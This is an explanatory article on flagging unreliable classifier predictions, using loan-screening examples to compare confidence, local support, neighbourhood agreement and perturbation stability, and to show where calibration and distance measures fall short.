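# Combining confidence, local support, neighbourhood agreement and perturbation stability to flag unreliable predictions

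## What does it mean to flag an unreliable prediction?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, using patterns learned from labelled examples. Most classifiers also output a probability with each label, and users tend to read it as a measure of how far to trust the label. Flagging unreliable predictions means adding a second rule, called a detector, that scores how likely each prediction is to be wrong. The detector changes which predictions people check before acting on them, but not the classifier or its labels.

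Accuracy cannot identify which individual predictions are unreliable because it is an average. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, distinguish how often a classifier is right from which of its predictions deserve trust, and argue that the latter matters more in deployment. A lender may know that its classifier is right 92 times in 100 without knowing which eight files to reopen. The difficult cases are high-confidence errors, which are wrong predictions whose confidence is at or above a stated threshold, such as 0.90. Many systems accept confident predictions automatically, so these errors go unnoticed, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*.

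### From a loan record to a confidence value

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a neural network. Each application is a table row listing the applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments. The bank trained the network on several thousand past loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". For a new applicant, the network turns the row into a list of internal numbers and uses them to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class.

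Suppose the logits are 2.9 for "repaid" and 0.46 for "defaulted". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08. The model predicts "repaid", the class with the larger probability, and 0.92 is its confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Other models for tabular data, such as ensembles of decision trees, compute probabilities differently, but their confidence can be defined the same way. For two classes, *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) defines confidence as the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of one class.

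Two closely related measures use the same probabilities. The margin is the gap between the two most probable classes, which for two classes is |2*p* − 1|, or 0.84 for this applicant. (Kalita and Singh instead measure the gap between the logits, here 2.44.) Entropy, which for two classes is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With natural logarithms it is 0.28 here, against a maximum of 0.69 for a fifty-fifty split.

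With only two classes, sorting the applicants by any of these measures gives the same order. With three or more classes, the measures can disagree. Suppose a medical classifier chooses among three diagnoses and outputs 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one patient, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. Both predictions have a confidence of 0.50. The first patient's prediction is less certain by margin (0.01 against 0.25), but the second patient's is less certain by entropy (1.04 against 0.74).

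*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) suggests that the 0.92 should not be taken very literally. A network trained to read handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. On real digits, its wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Wrong answers still tended to have lower confidence than right ones, so confidence was useful for ranking predictions even though it was a poor estimate of the probability that they were correct. Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to separate these two properties.

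### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Misclassification detection, also known as failure prediction, is the task of ranking a particular model's errors above its correct predictions. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

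To measure it, the bank needs held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training. A model can fit its training loans so closely that it makes hardly any errors on them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that detectors that learn from training-set mistakes can fail for this reason. Here are five held-out loans, three with correct predictions and two with errors.

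| Loan | Prediction | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | repaid | 0.97 |
| B | repaid | defaulted | 0.92 |
| C | repaid | repaid | 0.88 |
| D | defaulted | defaulted | 0.74 |
| E | repaid | defaulted | 0.61 |

This detector treats low confidence as suspicious. Two errors and three correct predictions make six pairs, each with one error and one correct prediction. Error E has lower confidence than A, C and D, so the detector ranks all three of E's pairs correctly. Error B has lower confidence than A but higher than C and D, so the detector ranks only one of B's pairs correctly. The AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

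Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so among all loans with confidence 0.80, it should be right about 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues write the condition as P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p\*) = p\* for every value p\* between 0 and 1, where ŷ is the predicted label, y the true one and p̂ the confidence. The expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a model is from meeting this condition. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

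A well-calibrated model can be useless for finding errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the extreme case, a model that is perfectly calibrated because it outputs the average outcome for every input. If 12% of loans default, this model predicts "repaid" for every loan with confidence 0.88 and is right 88% of the time. Its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

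Confidence scores can also rank predictions well but be poorly calibrated. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulated two models that predict identical labels. The first model's confidence equalled its true chance of being right, and the second model's confidence was the same values compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but the order of the predictions was the same, so both models had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting their own errors.

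Training for better calibration can worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. Zhu and colleagues tested label smoothing, which has a record of improving calibration and trains the network towards softened targets instead of full certainty. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC of one network fell from 0.908 to 0.819. They suggest that such methods often reduce overconfidence by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy, which can push the confidences of right and wrong answers closer together.

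Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated it as a separate problem from misclassification detection, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the name. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes shifts that preserve the labels from shifts that introduce new classes. If a loan model is used on applicants from a new region, with different incomes and debts, the labels are preserved because "repaid" and "defaulted" still cover every outcome. A patient whose disease is not on a classifier's list of diagnoses belongs to a new class.

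A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape missing from its training data. It may well correctly label the animal an ape. It can also misclassify an ordinary photograph of a bear, yet a test of outlier detection would count accepting that photograph as correct.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows the conflict in trained networks. Li and colleagues trained two copies of one architecture on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One copy had standard training, and the other used CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix copy was slightly more accurate and better at separating the photographs from images of handwritten digits, but its confidence was a worse guide to its errors on the photographs.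 They conclude that familiarity and trust in the label need separate scores, each with its own threshold.

In selective prediction, a system accepts predictions that score at least τ, a threshold chosen in advance, and abstains on the rest. The key quantity is the error rate among accepted predictions at a given share accepted, which risk-coverage measures summarise. That error rate depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks its predictions. A very accurate classifier with a mediocre ranking can let fewer errors through than a weak classifier with a good one.

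Jaeger and colleagues found a real example of this with ConfidNet, an add-on network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet to improve error ranking. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it ranked errors better than a baseline that runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. But the baseline's classifier was more accurate, and the baseline let through fewer errors over the full range of thresholds. That second result matters for choosing a complete system, while the ranking, measured with the classifier held fixed, is the better guide for choosing a detector to add to an existing classifier.

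### The four cues

A cue is one measured quantity that serves as evidence about whether a prediction is right. Multi-cue detectors draw on four:

- Confidence is the probability the model gives to its predicted class. How strongly do the model's outputs favour this label?
- Local support is how well the training data cover the region around the input, whatever their labels. Were there cases like this one to learn from?
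- Neighbourhood agreement is the share of the input's nearest labelled examples that carry the predicted label. Did similar cases turn out the way the model predicts?
- Perturbation stability is how little the prediction changes when someone alters the input in ways that should preserve its true label. Would a trivially different version of this case get the same answer?

Local support and neighbourhood agreement both rely on nearest neighbours. To find an applicant's *k* nearest neighbours, a program computes the distance from the applicant's row to every stored training row and keeps the *k* closest rows. The columns need to be on a common scale first, or differences in income, measured in pounds, would far outweigh differences in the number of missed payments.

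Distance between raw pixels works badly for images because two photographs of the same animal can differ in almost every pixel. Detectors for images therefore usually compare feature vectors, which are the network's internal representations of inputs, normally taken from the layer just before the final classifier. In one image network that Shin and Kim study, each feature vector is a list of 768 numbers. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have feature vectors that are close together, and Shin and Kim use the distance to the 100th nearest training example as a sign of how typical an input is. However, these distances depend on what the network learned, including its mistakes.

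The classifier marked loan B "repaid" at 0.92, but the loan defaulted. Suppose its ten nearest past loans lie at ordinary distances, so local support is good, but seven of them defaulted, so neighbourhood agreement is only 0.3. Suppose also that a 1% change in recorded income lowers the predicted probability of repayment from 0.92 to 0.55. Confidence alone would give no reason to flag the prediction, but the low agreement and poor stability both would.

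Cenacchi and colleagues build their detector on the hypothesis that dangerous overconfidence shows up in this sort of conflict, where certainty is high but local evidence is weak or the prediction is unstable. The hypothesis is reasonable, but some errors may not fit it. Kalita and Singh found that some models for retinal scans made many wrong predictions that did not change under rotation, blur and other mild changes, so a stability check would not flag them.

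### What happens to a flagged prediction

Flagging a prediction does not correct it. Corbière and colleagues write that the system can then hand the case to a person, pass it to a back-up system (a car might consult other sensors), or trigger an alarm. In the medical pipeline that Bernhardt and colleagues describe, the software accepts predictions above a threshold and refers the others to a human expert. Referral does not guarantee a correct answer, because they cite evidence that a model's wrong prediction can mislead even expert readers. It may therefore matter whether the reviewer sees the model's answer before forming a view.

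The review budget is the share of predictions that people have time to check. With 1,000 applications a week and a budget of 5%, loan officers read the 50 files that the detector ranks as most suspicious. Cenacchi and colleagues use budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and measure the fraction of all high-confidence errors that falls within the reviewed share. Picking predictions at random would catch about 20% of those errors at a 20% budget, which is a useful baseline.

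For the five loans in the table, a budget of 40% allows two reviews. A detector based on low confidence picks E and D. One of these is an error and the other is a correct prediction, so the detector misses the other error, B. If a further cue moved B into the top two, the two reviews would catch both errors and the AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 1.

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 weekly predictions have confidence of 0.90 or more. An officer who reviews the files in order of increasing confidence must read the other 300 before reaching any high-confidence error, so with a review budget of 30% or less, the officer will catch none of those errors.

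## Why does any single cue miss some errors?

An error escapes a detector when it looks ordinary by whatever the detector measures. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence leaves many errors hidden.

### Calibration does not separate errors from correct predictions

Suppose a perfectly calibrated loan model makes 6,000 predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.95. About 300 of them will be wrong, but confidence can't be used to identify which ones because all 6,000 have the same score. A loan officer who uses only confidence to pick files from this group will read about 20 for every error found.

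Another cue can help if it splits the group into parts with different error rates. Suppose neighbourhood agreement is high for 5,000 of these applicants and low for the other 1,000, and the model is wrong about 2% of the high-agreement cases (100 errors) and 20% of the low-agreement cases (200 errors). The model is still right 95% of the time and still calibrated, but an officer who reads only the 1,000 low-agreement files will find two-thirds of the errors.

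*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) connects this to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. A model calibrated within the high- and low-agreement groups would have given them average confidences of 0.98 and 0.80, and agreement would have added much less. In general, if no second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier is effectively multicalibrated. A new cue is useful only if it carries information about errors that the confidence value does not already contain.

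Some of the 300 errors may be undetectable by any cue. Two applicants can have identical rows, with the same income, debt, job history and missed payments, yet one repays and the other defaults. Any score computed from the row will be the same for both. Rabanser and Papernot call this source of error Bayes noise, and it affects even the best possible classifier.

Recalibrating the model does not solve this problem. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax, with *T* chosen on held-out data. With two classes, the confidence becomes 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/*T*)), where Δ is the gap between the logits. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.77 for the applicant with a gap of 2.44, and from 0.97 to 0.85 for a loan with a larger gap. A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so the applicants stay in the same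 order. Fewer predictions clear a threshold of 0.90, but reviewing the 50 least confident predictions still means reviewing the same 50 files.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) shows that calibration can improve greatly without any change in ranking. It tested language models as content moderators and found that all the general-purpose ones were badly overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the ranking of items, so the risk at each level of coverage was also unchanged.

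With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At a temperature of 1, the first input has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the second input has the higher confidence, 0.428 against 0.411. Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes with logits well below the highest, and the first input has two of these while the second has only one.

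Two inputs swap places in the confidence ranking whenever their confidence curves cross an odd number of times between the old temperature and the new one, so Rabanser and Papernot's claim that such swaps need finely tuned logits seems too strong. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) constructs three four-class images whose order changes both at a temperature of 0.3 and at 3.

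In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks of different sizes, but barely narrowed the gap between each network's accuracy on accepted predictions and the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed that gap the most, since averaging can substantially reorder predictions. Some other recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every prediction in a bin the same score, which removes any ordering within the bin.

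*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) also concludes that the methods from two decades of calibration research generally preserve rankings, so they do not help separate errors from correct predictions.

### Confidence reduces many features to one number

Shin and Kim offer a geometric reason why confidence might miss evidence already present in the network. Confidence is a single number that depends on hundreds of features.

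Confidence can miss errors because it barely responds to small changes in most feature directions. For a given feature vector, confidence rises fastest in one direction (its gradient), and small movements at right angles to the gradient do not change it to first order, just as a short step across a hillside barely changes your height. The image network ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so confidence is locally insensitive to 767 of 768 independent directions. Two photographs can differ along any of these and have nearly the same confidence, even if one of them looks unlike anything the network has classified correctly before.

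The logits can still hold this information, because ViT-B/16 has 1,000 logits in this setting, enough to preserve all 768 features. The features are lost only when the logits are reduced to one probability.

Any single score, even that of an ideal detector, has only one gradient direction at each point, so the fact that confidence stays constant along 767 of 768 directions does not show how much useful evidence it misses. Many of those directions may have nothing to do with errors, such as a slight change in the colour of the background. The argument also holds only for small movements, because the gradient direction changes from one input to the next. Shin and Kim therefore treat variation along these directions as necessary, but not sufficient, for a cue to add to confidence.

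### Confidence can be high far from the training data

The argument so far concerns inputs that resemble the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that many networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) become more confident as inputs move further from that data. A ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero.

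A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, the logits change at constant rates. Unless two or more logits tie for the highest rate, one logit's lead over the others grows without limit and confidence approaches 1.

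If the logit gap between two classes grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, it reaches 5 after 10 units, which gives a confidence of 0.993, and 10 after 20 units, which gives 0.99995. A temperature of 2 only doubles the distance needed to reach the same confidence.

Hein and colleagues checked this with images of random noise. They scaled each image until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which it always did. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixels have a fixed range and scaled images usually exceed it. But when Hein and colleagues forced the pixels back into that range, each of the four ordinarily trained networks still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem may apply more directly to tabular data, because columns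 such as income and debt have no natural upper limit.

High confidence far from the data is a property of the architecture. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, which compute their outputs from distances to training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to the network, with a guarantee that arbitrarily high confidence will not occur. Both remedies change the classifier, but a detector has to work with the classifier as it is, so distance from the training data is an obvious second cue. Distance does not prove an error, though, because an applicant whose income is far above any in the training data may well repay.

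### Changing class frequencies mislead confidence

Confidence also depends on how common each class was in the training data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, simulated two overlapping classes that were equally common in training. They used the best possible classifier for those data, which was perfectly calibrated. They then made one class four times as common as the other. Most of the inputs to which the classifier gave roughly even odds now belonged to the more common class.

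Bayes' rule gives the correction if the inputs within each class still have the same distribution. The correction multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the simulation, the ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so a probability of 0.5 for the more common class becomes 0.8.

Suppose a recession raises the bank's default rate from 12% to 24%. A calibrated "repaid" prediction at 0.92 now has only about a 0.83 chance of being right, while a "defaulted" prediction at 0.85 has a 0.93 chance. The second prediction is now safer than the first, but confidence still ranks it as riskier. A change in class frequencies can therefore damage the ranking of errors as well as calibration.

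According to *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022), the largest source of unassessed uncertainty in its confidence estimates is the mismatch between how often classes appear in testing and in use. This conclusion followed an accident of data collection that added about 3,000 new examples of one class of biological sequences to the 1,227 already in the test set. The added examples could only raise the estimated confidence for that class.

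*Shift Happens* (2021) describes a new payment card that may have produced too few frauds to train a new classifier but enough data to estimate how common fraud is. The issuer may then be able to adjust the old classifier's probabilities to the new fraud rate. Neighbourhood agreement would not remove the need for this adjustment, because the neighbours come from the old data and their labels reflect the old fraud rate too.

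### What the other cues miss

Local support ignores labels, so it misses errors in dense regions where the classes overlap. Suppose the bank has made 400 past loans to people with middling incomes and moderate debts, of which 220 were repaid. A new applicant in this group has high local support, but the best prediction, "repaid", will be wrong 45% of the time.

Confidence should do better here, because a well-trained model will give a probability near 0.55, but it may not if the network has overfitted to randomness in its training labels. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) examines whether there are data distributions on which temperature scaling provably fails to calibrate a model while changes to training succeed. Overlap limits what a detector can achieve, however well the model is calibrated. Rabanser and Papernot used relabelled versions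 of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to find the images that people disagreed about most, and accuracy on accepted predictions was lower where disagreement was higher. Local support can also be a poor guide to errors in general. Shin and Kim tested two standard distance scores on ViT-B/16, and both ranked errors no better than chance.

Neighbourhood agreement can fail when an applicant belongs to a rare subgroup. Suppose seasonal workers default far more often than other people with the same recorded income and debt, but the training data contain only 30 of them. A seasonal worker's ten nearest neighbours might be one seasonal worker who defaulted and nine permanent employees who repaid. The model predicts "repaid" and agreement is 0.9, but the applicant defaults. The majority outnumbers the subgroup, which causes both the wrong prediction and the high agreement.

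Confidence has a related weakness. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that accepting only confident predictions raised average accuracy but could widen accuracy gaps between groups, especially when the data contained spurious correlations, meaning features that usually go with a label in training without determining it. Even on datasets where every group gained, the groups that started with higher accuracy gained more.

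Neighbourhood agreement can miss errors caused by wrong labels in the training data. If one branch recorded written-off loans as "repaid", the model will learn to predict "repaid" for similar applicants, and their neighbours will all agree. These predictions would also be scored as correct on held-out data from the same branch. Finding the errors requires an independent check of the loan outcomes.

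Neighbourhood agreement also depends on whether the nearest neighbours are truly similar. Trust Score detects errors by comparing the classifier with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. Qiu and Miikkulainen note that it sometimes does worse than confidence on high-dimensional data.

Perturbation stability measures how close an input is to the model's decision boundary, where two classes are tied for the highest probability. It doesn't measure whether the boundary is in the right place. Suppose an applicant has a logit gap of 2.44 in favour of "repaid", and a 1% change in recorded income moves the gap by at most 0.05. Confidence will stay above 0.91 whether or not the applicant repays. An error deep inside the wrong class's region is therefore stable, like the wrong retinal predictions that Kalita and Singh found. Stability is also a weak cue far from the training data, since a small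 change has little effect on a very large logit gap.

Neighbourhood agreement may catch an error that is stable under perturbation if similar cases carry the true label. But Shin and Kim point out that some inputs are typical of an incorrect class in the network's feature space. The neighbours of such an input are close and carry the wrong label, and the prediction may be confident and stable, so all four cues can miss the error.

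### Which cue should respond to which error?

Corrupted inputs also cause errors. A camera may blur a photograph, or a clerk may type an income of £48,000 as £4,800. Rabanser and Papernot applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images and found that confidence became a worse guide to which predictions to accept as the corruption grew more severe. Local support may catch the clerk's mistake if the low income is unusual alongside a large existing debt. If the altered row looks like an ordinary applicant's, there is nothing unusual for any cue to detect.

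The table shows how each cue should behave for five types of error. The entries are expectations based on the reasoning above, to be tested against experiments. A real error can belong to more than one row.

| Error type | Confidence | Local support | Neighbourhood agreement | Perturbation stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class overlap | Should respond: the classes have similar probabilities | Should miss it: many similar cases exist | Should respond: similar cases have mixed labels | Should often respond: the boundary tends to be close |
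| Sparse region | Unreliable: confidence can be high far from the data | Should respond: the nearest cases are distant | Unreliable: distant neighbours are weak evidence | Unreliable: small changes barely affect a large logit gap |
| Rare subgroup | Often misses it: the majority pattern dominates training | Responds only if the subgroup's inputs look unusual | Often misses it: majority cases fill the neighbourhood | Often misses it: the boundary may be far away |
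| Corrupted input | Sometimes responds: damage can weaken the evidence for a class or imitate another class | Should often respond: damage tends to make inputs unusual | Sometimes responds: the damage determines which neighbours are nearest | Responds if the damage leaves the input near the boundary |
| Stable but wrong | Usually misses it: the logit gap tends to be large | Misses it if similar inputs are common in the training data | Responds if the neighbours carry the true label | Misses it: the prediction does not change |

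## How can nearby training data support or contradict a prediction?

Local support depends only on where the stored examples lie, while neighbourhood agreement also depends on their labels.

### Three measures of local support

The simplest measure of support is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it from feature vectors that they first divide by their own lengths:

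rₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z is the input's scaled feature vector, z₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest scaled training vector, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean (straight-line) length. A large value means poor support. With *k* = 50, a single stray training example cannot make an otherwise empty region look well covered. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead averages the distances to all *k* neighbours, and reports that Euclidean distance worked best of the distance functions tried.

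This measure makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it assumes that examples with nearby feature vectors are similar in ways that matter for the label. Sun and colleagues consider the scaling a key to good results, although it may make the measure less reliable far from the data. As an input to a ReLU network grows without limit, the direction of its feature vector usually converges. If many training examples share that direction, rₖ stays small however extreme the input becomes.

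Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of a class, allowing for the way features vary together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the squared distance to the closest class:

M(x) = minimum over classes of (f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m)

Here f is the input's feature vector, m is the average feature vector of a class, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.

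The covariance matters when an input combines ordinary values in an unusual way. Suppose income and existing debt, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.8 across the bank's past loans. One applicant is two standard deviations above average on both. Another is two below on income and two above on debt, as might happen if a clerk dropped a digit from the income. Both have a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.4 for the first applicant and 40 for the second.

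The formula assumes that each class forms a single Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested the feature vectors of each class for normality and rejected it. Shin and Kim found that the features of some image networks are much closer to Gaussian than those of others. The formula also needs the inverse of C, which doesn't exist if some features are exact combinations of others. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this is common and substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which exists for any matrix.

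Mahalanobis distance can still work well when its assumptions fail. Sun and colleagues compared it with rₖ on a network trained on CIFAR-10, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, rₖ wrongly accepted 29% of images from five unfamiliar sets, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance, though Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five. It accepted 9% of house-number images, compared with 28% for rₖ, but 84% of photographs of places, compared with 48%. It is hard to choose between them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, and these figures don't measure how well either distance finds errors on ordinary images.

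A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps at the input:

p̂(x) = (1 / *n*hᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

There are *n* training examples with *d* features each, *K* is the shape of the bump (usually Gaussian), and *h* is its width. The estimate assumes that one width suits the whole dataset. If *h* is too small, almost every new applicant appears to have no support, and if it is too large, the estimate hides real gaps in the data.

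The distance rₖ to the *k*-th neighbour also gives a density estimate, k/(*n*V rₖᵈ), where *n* is the number of training points and V is the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1. The estimate averages over a larger region where data are sparse and a smaller one where they are dense. With two features, doubling rₖ divides the estimated density by four.

### Which training data, and on what scale?

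A detector can measure distance to all the training data or only to examples of the predicted class. Suppose the model predicts "repaid" for an applicant whose case closely resembles several past loans, all of which defaulted. The nearest loans of any kind are close, but the nearest repaid loans may be far away. Distance to the predicted class therefore reflects both support and agreement, because it rises when an input is unusual and also when similar cases have a different label. This may make it a better single score, but it is harder for a reviewer to interpret, and a detector that also uses agreement will partly count the same evidence twice.

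When Shin and Kim used distance alone to rank the errors of one image network, whether they measured distance to all the training data or only to the predicted class mattered more than which distance measure they used. Class information seems less important for spotting unfamiliar inputs. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of Mahalanobis distance that ignores classes did almost as well as the original.

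Class sizes complicate the comparison. If the bank has 4,000 past loans and 480 defaulted, the 100th nearest defaulted loan is about a fifth of the way through its class in order of distance, while the 100th nearest repaid loan is only about 3% of the way through. Raw distances will tend to be larger for "defaulted" predictions, so it makes sense to compare each distance with typical distances for the same class.

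A distance of 3.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the distances of ordinary examples. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the *k*-th neighbour distances of the reference examples and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile. A threshold at the 95% quantile flags about one ordinary input in 20, provided that the distances of new ordinary inputs follow the same distribution as those of the reference examples. Training examples may not meet that condition in a learned feature space, because the network has already adjusted its features to fit them, so held-out examples are a safer basis for the threshold.

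Cenacchi and colleagues use training quantiles to turn a distance D into a support score between 0 and 1:

support = 1 − clip((D − q₅₀)/(q₉₅ − q₅₀), 0, 1)

Here q₅₀ and q₉₅ are the median and the 95% quantile of D in the training data, and "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If the quantiles are 0.9 and 2.1, an applicant with D = 1.5 has a support of 0.5. Half the training rows score exactly 1 and about 5% score 0. Because every applicant with D above q₉₅ scores 0, the score does not distinguish a fairly unusual applicant from an extremely unusual one.

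Their D is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the training mean, averaged over all columns. It therefore measures closeness to the overall mean rather than to nearby training points. If the bank's customers are mostly students and retired people, an applicant halfway between the two groups has excellent support by this measure, even if the bank has never lent to anyone similar. D also does not account for correlations between columns, so the applicant with high income and high debt and the one with low income and high debt both get D = 4.

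### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

Every measure so far depends on some examples being clearly closer than others. This contrast fades as the number of independent features grows. Suppose the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. For two random examples, each feature adds 2 to the squared distance on average, with a variance of 8. The total over *d* features has a mean of 2*d* and a standard deviation of √(8*d*), so its spread relative to its mean is √(2/*d*). This is 71% for four features and 5% for 768, at which point most examples are about equally far apart.

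Irrelevant columns make distances less useful well before that. Suppose the bank adds 50 columns unrelated to repayment. They contribute about 100, give or take 20, to the squared distance between two applicants. A difference of three standard deviations in missed payments contributes only 9, so applicants with very different payment records can easily end up as neighbours.

The problem is less severe in real data because features are rarely independent. If photographs are described by 768 features, those features may vary along far fewer directions, and the contrast between distances depends mainly on that smaller number, called the intrinsic dimension. A detector can also discard directions with little variation before measuring distance, although those directions may still matter for errors.

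### Agreement compares the neighbours with the prediction

Agreement is the share of the *k* nearest labelled examples that have the predicted label, ŷ. Purity is the share of those same neighbours that have the most common label among them. Purity can be high when agreement is low, as these three "repaid" predictions show.

| Neighbours that repaid | Neighbours that defaulted | Agreement | Purity |
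|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The last applicant's neighbours contradict the prediction as strongly as possible, but purity is as high as for the first applicant. With two classes, purity is the larger of agreement and 1 − agreement, so it can be calculated from agreement, but not the reverse.

Cenacchi and colleagues define "neighborhood agreement" as purity, the larger of the two class shares among the neighbours. Their fixed scoring formula adds 0.70 × (1 − purity) to a prediction's suspicion score, so ten neighbours that all contradict the prediction add nothing, just like ten that all support it. Their learned detector also receives a feature called agr_pred, which presumably compares the neighbours with the prediction.

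Agreement is a noisy estimate because it uses few examples. If a share *p* of similar cases carries the predicted label, and the *k* neighbours are independent draws from those cases, the standard error of the agreement is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). For *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 10, this is about 0.13, and around 12% of such inputs will have an agreement of 0.6 or less by chance. Raising *k* to 100 reduces the standard error to 0.04.

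Near-duplicates make the estimate noisier than the formula implies. If one customer renewed the same loan ten times, those ten rows are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. In *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use neighbour agreement to judge the quality of a dataset's labels, and remove near-duplicate images of each person so that they do not inflate the agreement.

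The drawback of a larger *k* is that the extra neighbours are less similar to the input. With only 30 seasonal workers in the bank's data, 100 neighbours must include at least 70 people who are not seasonal workers. Sun and colleagues tried ten values of *k* between 1 and 5,000 for their distance measure and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. These values are 1% and 40% of the images in a class, respectively, so there is no obvious rule for choosing *k* on a new dataset.

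Cenacchi and colleagues tested their detector with 5, 10 and 20 neighbours (*k*) on the three datasets where it did best. At a 20% review budget, the share of high-confidence errors it caught exceeded that of earlier methods by an average of 36, 44 and 50 percentage points, respectively. The larger gains may not come from better estimates of neighbourhood agreement, because the detector also uses neighbours to create its perturbed inputs.

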